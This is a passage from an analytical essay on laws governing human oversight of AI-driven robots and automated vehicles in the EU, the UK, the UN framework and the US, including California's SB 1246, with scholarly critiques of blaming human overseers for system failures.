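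### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a surgical robot, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse its decisions. They also need a stop button, or something similar, that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the robot and, if it finds a risk, suspend its use and tell the manufacturer.

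A hospital couldn't comply with these rules by seating an untrained assistant beside the robot. But neither article requires anyone to measure how often a surgeon catches the robot about to clip the wrong duct. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't "effective" without such a measurement, and the technical standards that companies use to show compliance might require one. Otherwise, a manufacturer could probably cite a clear display, a stop button and a training course as evidence of compliance.

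Article 14 also requires, unusually for a law, that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias.

The AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, and robots have no equivalent rule. For those systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because second inspectors in Cymek's experiments searched for less time when they could see their partner's marks.

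Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help identify risks. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article doesn't list camera images, reasoning traces or the other data an auditor needs to rerun a model. Six months is also short. The earliest event that Waymo attributed to its school-bus fault happened on 22 September 2025, and NHTSA opened its recall query more than 13 months later. The Act doesn't govern Waymo's American cars, but a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted that record in March 2026.

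Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The article doesn't specify random sampling, so a plan based on complaints and flagged cases might comply, although it would miss mistakes that nobody noticed.

None of these duties binds a robot manufacturer yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the European Commission had wanted to link the start date to readiness, but the final text sets fixed delays. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

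### Machines, medical devices and vehicles

The AI Act's duties apply directly to some products, alongside the ordinary safety law for those products. For others, including cars and aircraft, the EU must take those duties into account when it writes new rules for the product. Until it does, the manufacturer follows only the product's own law.

Medical devices are on the direct route. A surgical robot's AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as is normal for such robots. These robots are still regulated during the delay to 2028, because European medical-device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the indirect route as well.

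Machinery started on the direct route, but the Omnibus appears to have moved it most of the way to the other route. On 13 May 2026, the draft Omnibus's title still mentioned only the AI Act and the aviation safety regulation, but the final title adds the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) concluded in May that the Omnibus shifts industrial AI towards each sector's own safety law. The manufacturer of a warehouse robot or a working humanoid will therefore probably find its oversight duties mainly in the Machinery Regulation.

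These duties are more concrete than those in Article 14. Where relevant, a mobile machine that works autonomously must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and the machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that call for intervention. The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off.

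This tests the equipment well but doesn't test the supervisor. The alert also depends on the robot detecting the danger, so a robot that misreads a scene with high confidence could still meet the rule as far as its designers can tell. The regulation doesn't limit how many robots one person may supervise. Its record-keeping rules are stricter than the AI Act's. For software that performs a safety function, manufacturers must make sure that data on its safety-related decisions are kept for a year and a log of the safety software versions installed after sale for five.

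Vehicles follow the indirect route. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles let a remote operator ask a car to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes while it is stationary. The operator may not drive it. This amounts to an approval gate written into law, but the rules set no minimum for how often the operator must be right. (Drones come under aviation law, which the Omnibus also amends.)

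### UN and British rules for cars

UN Regulation 157 requires cars that keep their lane at Level 3 to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, using signs such as eye and head movements. After requesting a takeover, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping by itself. That is much longer than the three seconds the Tempe operator took to answer an alert. But the checks show only that the driver is available, and available drivers still crashed on Victor and colleagues' test track.

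The same regulation requires a recorder that stores when the system was switched on and off, when it requested a takeover, when the driver overrode it and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These times can show whether the person or the car was driving at a given second, but not what the car detected or why it acted. The regulation doesn't cover cars like the one in Austin, because the United States isn't party to the UN agreement behind it. UN members have spent several years drafting a regulation for automated driving systems of all kinds, which they plan to adopt in 2026.

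Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, a company must accept responsibility for how a vehicle drives before the vehicle may drive itself. Safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drove itself but must still respond to a takeover request. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

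That is close to a duty to detect errors, although the licence conditions will determine how much proof is needed. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and senior managers can be liable.

### Federal rules in the United States

Under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, companies must report a crash if an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. They must report the most serious crashes within five days and lesser ones monthly. The order didn't apply when the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin, because there was no crash. NHTSA can still demand records, as it did from Waymo, but only after it hears about a problem and suspects a defect.

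The order also collects crash reports without the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Two proposals would change this. The AV Safety Data Act, which Senator Markey introduced in January 2026, would add miles travelled and unplanned stops. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House discussion draft from the same month, would replace the order with a national database. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), the database would include quarterly mileage for driverless trucks, and states could no longer require crash reports already covered by the database. Neither proposal would show how often remote staff give wrong answers.

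Markey also promised a separate bill on remote assistance, but it imposes no requirements yet. When Senator Markey's office (2026) published his findings on 31 March, it said he would "soon" introduce standards for where remote staff work, how much delay is acceptable, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report. *Sens. Markey, Blumenthal Demand NHTSA Require Greater Transparency from Tesla* (2026), a release of 16 June, summarizes his work on vehicles but doesn't mention such a bill, and there has been no public sign of one since.

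On 8 July, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Three weeks later it opened a public docket for new guidance that will cover remote assistance, and it is funding work on a national performance standard, as Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports. Guidance doesn't bind companies, but a performance standard could eventually bind them. The standard could also require testing the car and its remote staff together, as Koopman recommends.

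Several other proposals concern where staff must be located. The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill in Congress, would require remote staff for driverless trucks to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). It would also require a human operator on board any automated commercial vehicle that carries minors or placarded hazardous materials, as CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* explains.

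Minneapolis is considering a rule that would require little more than a person's presence. *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars* (Timar-Wilcox, 2026) reports that the proposed ordinance would require every driverless car to have a driver, who would earn the minimum wage. A person in the seat can help police move a stranded car, and the rule would protect some jobs. As a check on the software, though, it would give the driver the same job as the Tempe operator, with nothing to keep the driver attentive.

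### California's rules on remote staff

California has the most detailed American rules. A company that runs cars with nobody on board must already answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads" and be able to immobilise a car or have it moved. The time limit addresses a real problem, since dispatchers were left on hold during the San Francisco power failure. The awareness requirement is harder to take literally, because pilots in Xu and colleagues' study could not keep track of the whole fleet when it had more than about ten drones, and Waymo has thousands of cars.

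Since July 2026, California police have also been able to give a company a notice when they see one of its cars break a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours, and new rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) require it to report driving-system failures and immobilised vehicles as well as collisions, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Unlike the federal order, a notice can cover an illegal pass that injures nobody, if an officer sees it.

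SB 1246 adds a duty about capacity. An earlier version, which a California Legislature analysis describes, required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected that the bill prescribed methods instead of performance. On staffing, this was a fair complaint. In the invented example of 2,000 cars and 70 agents, the ratio would have required 667 staff, of whom about 17 would be busy on an ordinary day. (It would have covered the power failure easily, since that took about 267.)

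GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, but its summary still describes the old ratio. The enacted text instead requires companies, from July 2028, to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for help, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they have planned for. If companies comply, a backlog like the one in San Francisco shouldn't happen. But the staffing duty has an exception for cars whose mobile connection suffers from a wider network failure, and the mobile network reportedly failed in San Francisco that night. The exception seems reasonable for a car that can't send a request, but not for one that sends it and then waits in a queue.

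The location rule also became narrower. The law's opening findings state that anyone who controls a car remotely or gives it "remote input" must be in the United States, to limit delay, but the requirement itself applies only to remote drivers, who must also hold a licence valid in California. Tesla's remote drivers already work in the United States, and Waymo's agents in the Philippines only give advice, so the rule probably wouldn't require any of them to move. In February, Senator Markey's office named Florida as the only state that required remote operators to be in the country.

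SB 1246 improves the records. Every three months, companies must give the DMV data on immobilised cars, crashes, fleetwide failures and how quickly their local technicians arrived, and the DMV must publish summary statistics. The official digest of the law doesn't list wrong answers by remote staff. An agent who instantly but wrongly replied "No" about an active school bus would therefore satisfy the duty to respond, and the mistake would appear in the data only if it led to a reportable event such as a crash.

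### Blame without capacity

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people can be blamed for systems they barely control. Elish calls such a human operator a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, leaving the pilots to handle an aircraft they misunderstood.

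The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits her description. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had removed safeguards and left the operator to watch alone, but an attentive driver would have had time to stop, so she had more control than the term suggests.

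The remote agent in Austin is a better example. The agent didn't choose the ambiguous question or decide how much the car would rely on the reply, yet School Bus Fleet blamed human error in its headline.

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that most of them rely on people to catch errors, which, on the evidence, they can't do reliably. When a government adopts a risky system on the condition that a person checks it, the system looks safer than it is, because the person misses many of its errors, as reviewers do in experiments. The agency and the seller can then blame the person who approved it when something goes wrong.

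Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the system at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case to public review. He was writing about government decisions about people, where a reviewer may never learn the right answer. Oversight of robots is easier to test, because a company can plant failures and count how many the reviewer stops. A regulator could ask for that count before accepting a human check as part of a safety case. A reviewer who catches 30% of wrong actions is still useful, as long as the safety case doesn't assume a higher rate.

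The reply to Elish and Green is that responsibility can change how people and companies behave, even when it doesn't guarantee detection. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that people held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than others. Responsibility seems to achieve something that training and instructions alone don't. The result also suggests holding remote agents accountable for accuracy and being careful about rewarding them for speed.

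Overseers also need the authority to stop the robot, and Article 26 requires that they have it. This should make it harder for a hospital to punish a nurse who halts a surgical robot over a false alarm. In Uber's case, responsibility changed the company's behavior more than the operator's. The operator ignored the ban on phones, but after the crash Uber tightened its supervision and restored the safeguards it had removed.

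Responsibility can also make people too cautious. A remote agent who risks losing certification over one wrong approval, but nothing over a needless refusal, has good reason to refuse whenever in doubt. That caution may be welcome at a school bus, but it would block the streets when hundreds of cars are waiting at dark traffic lights. The British approach partly avoids this by making a company responsible for how the car drives and protecting the user-in-charge from prosecution for it. An agent's employer can still dismiss them for a wrong answer, and none of these laws requires the employer to check whether the question was clear.
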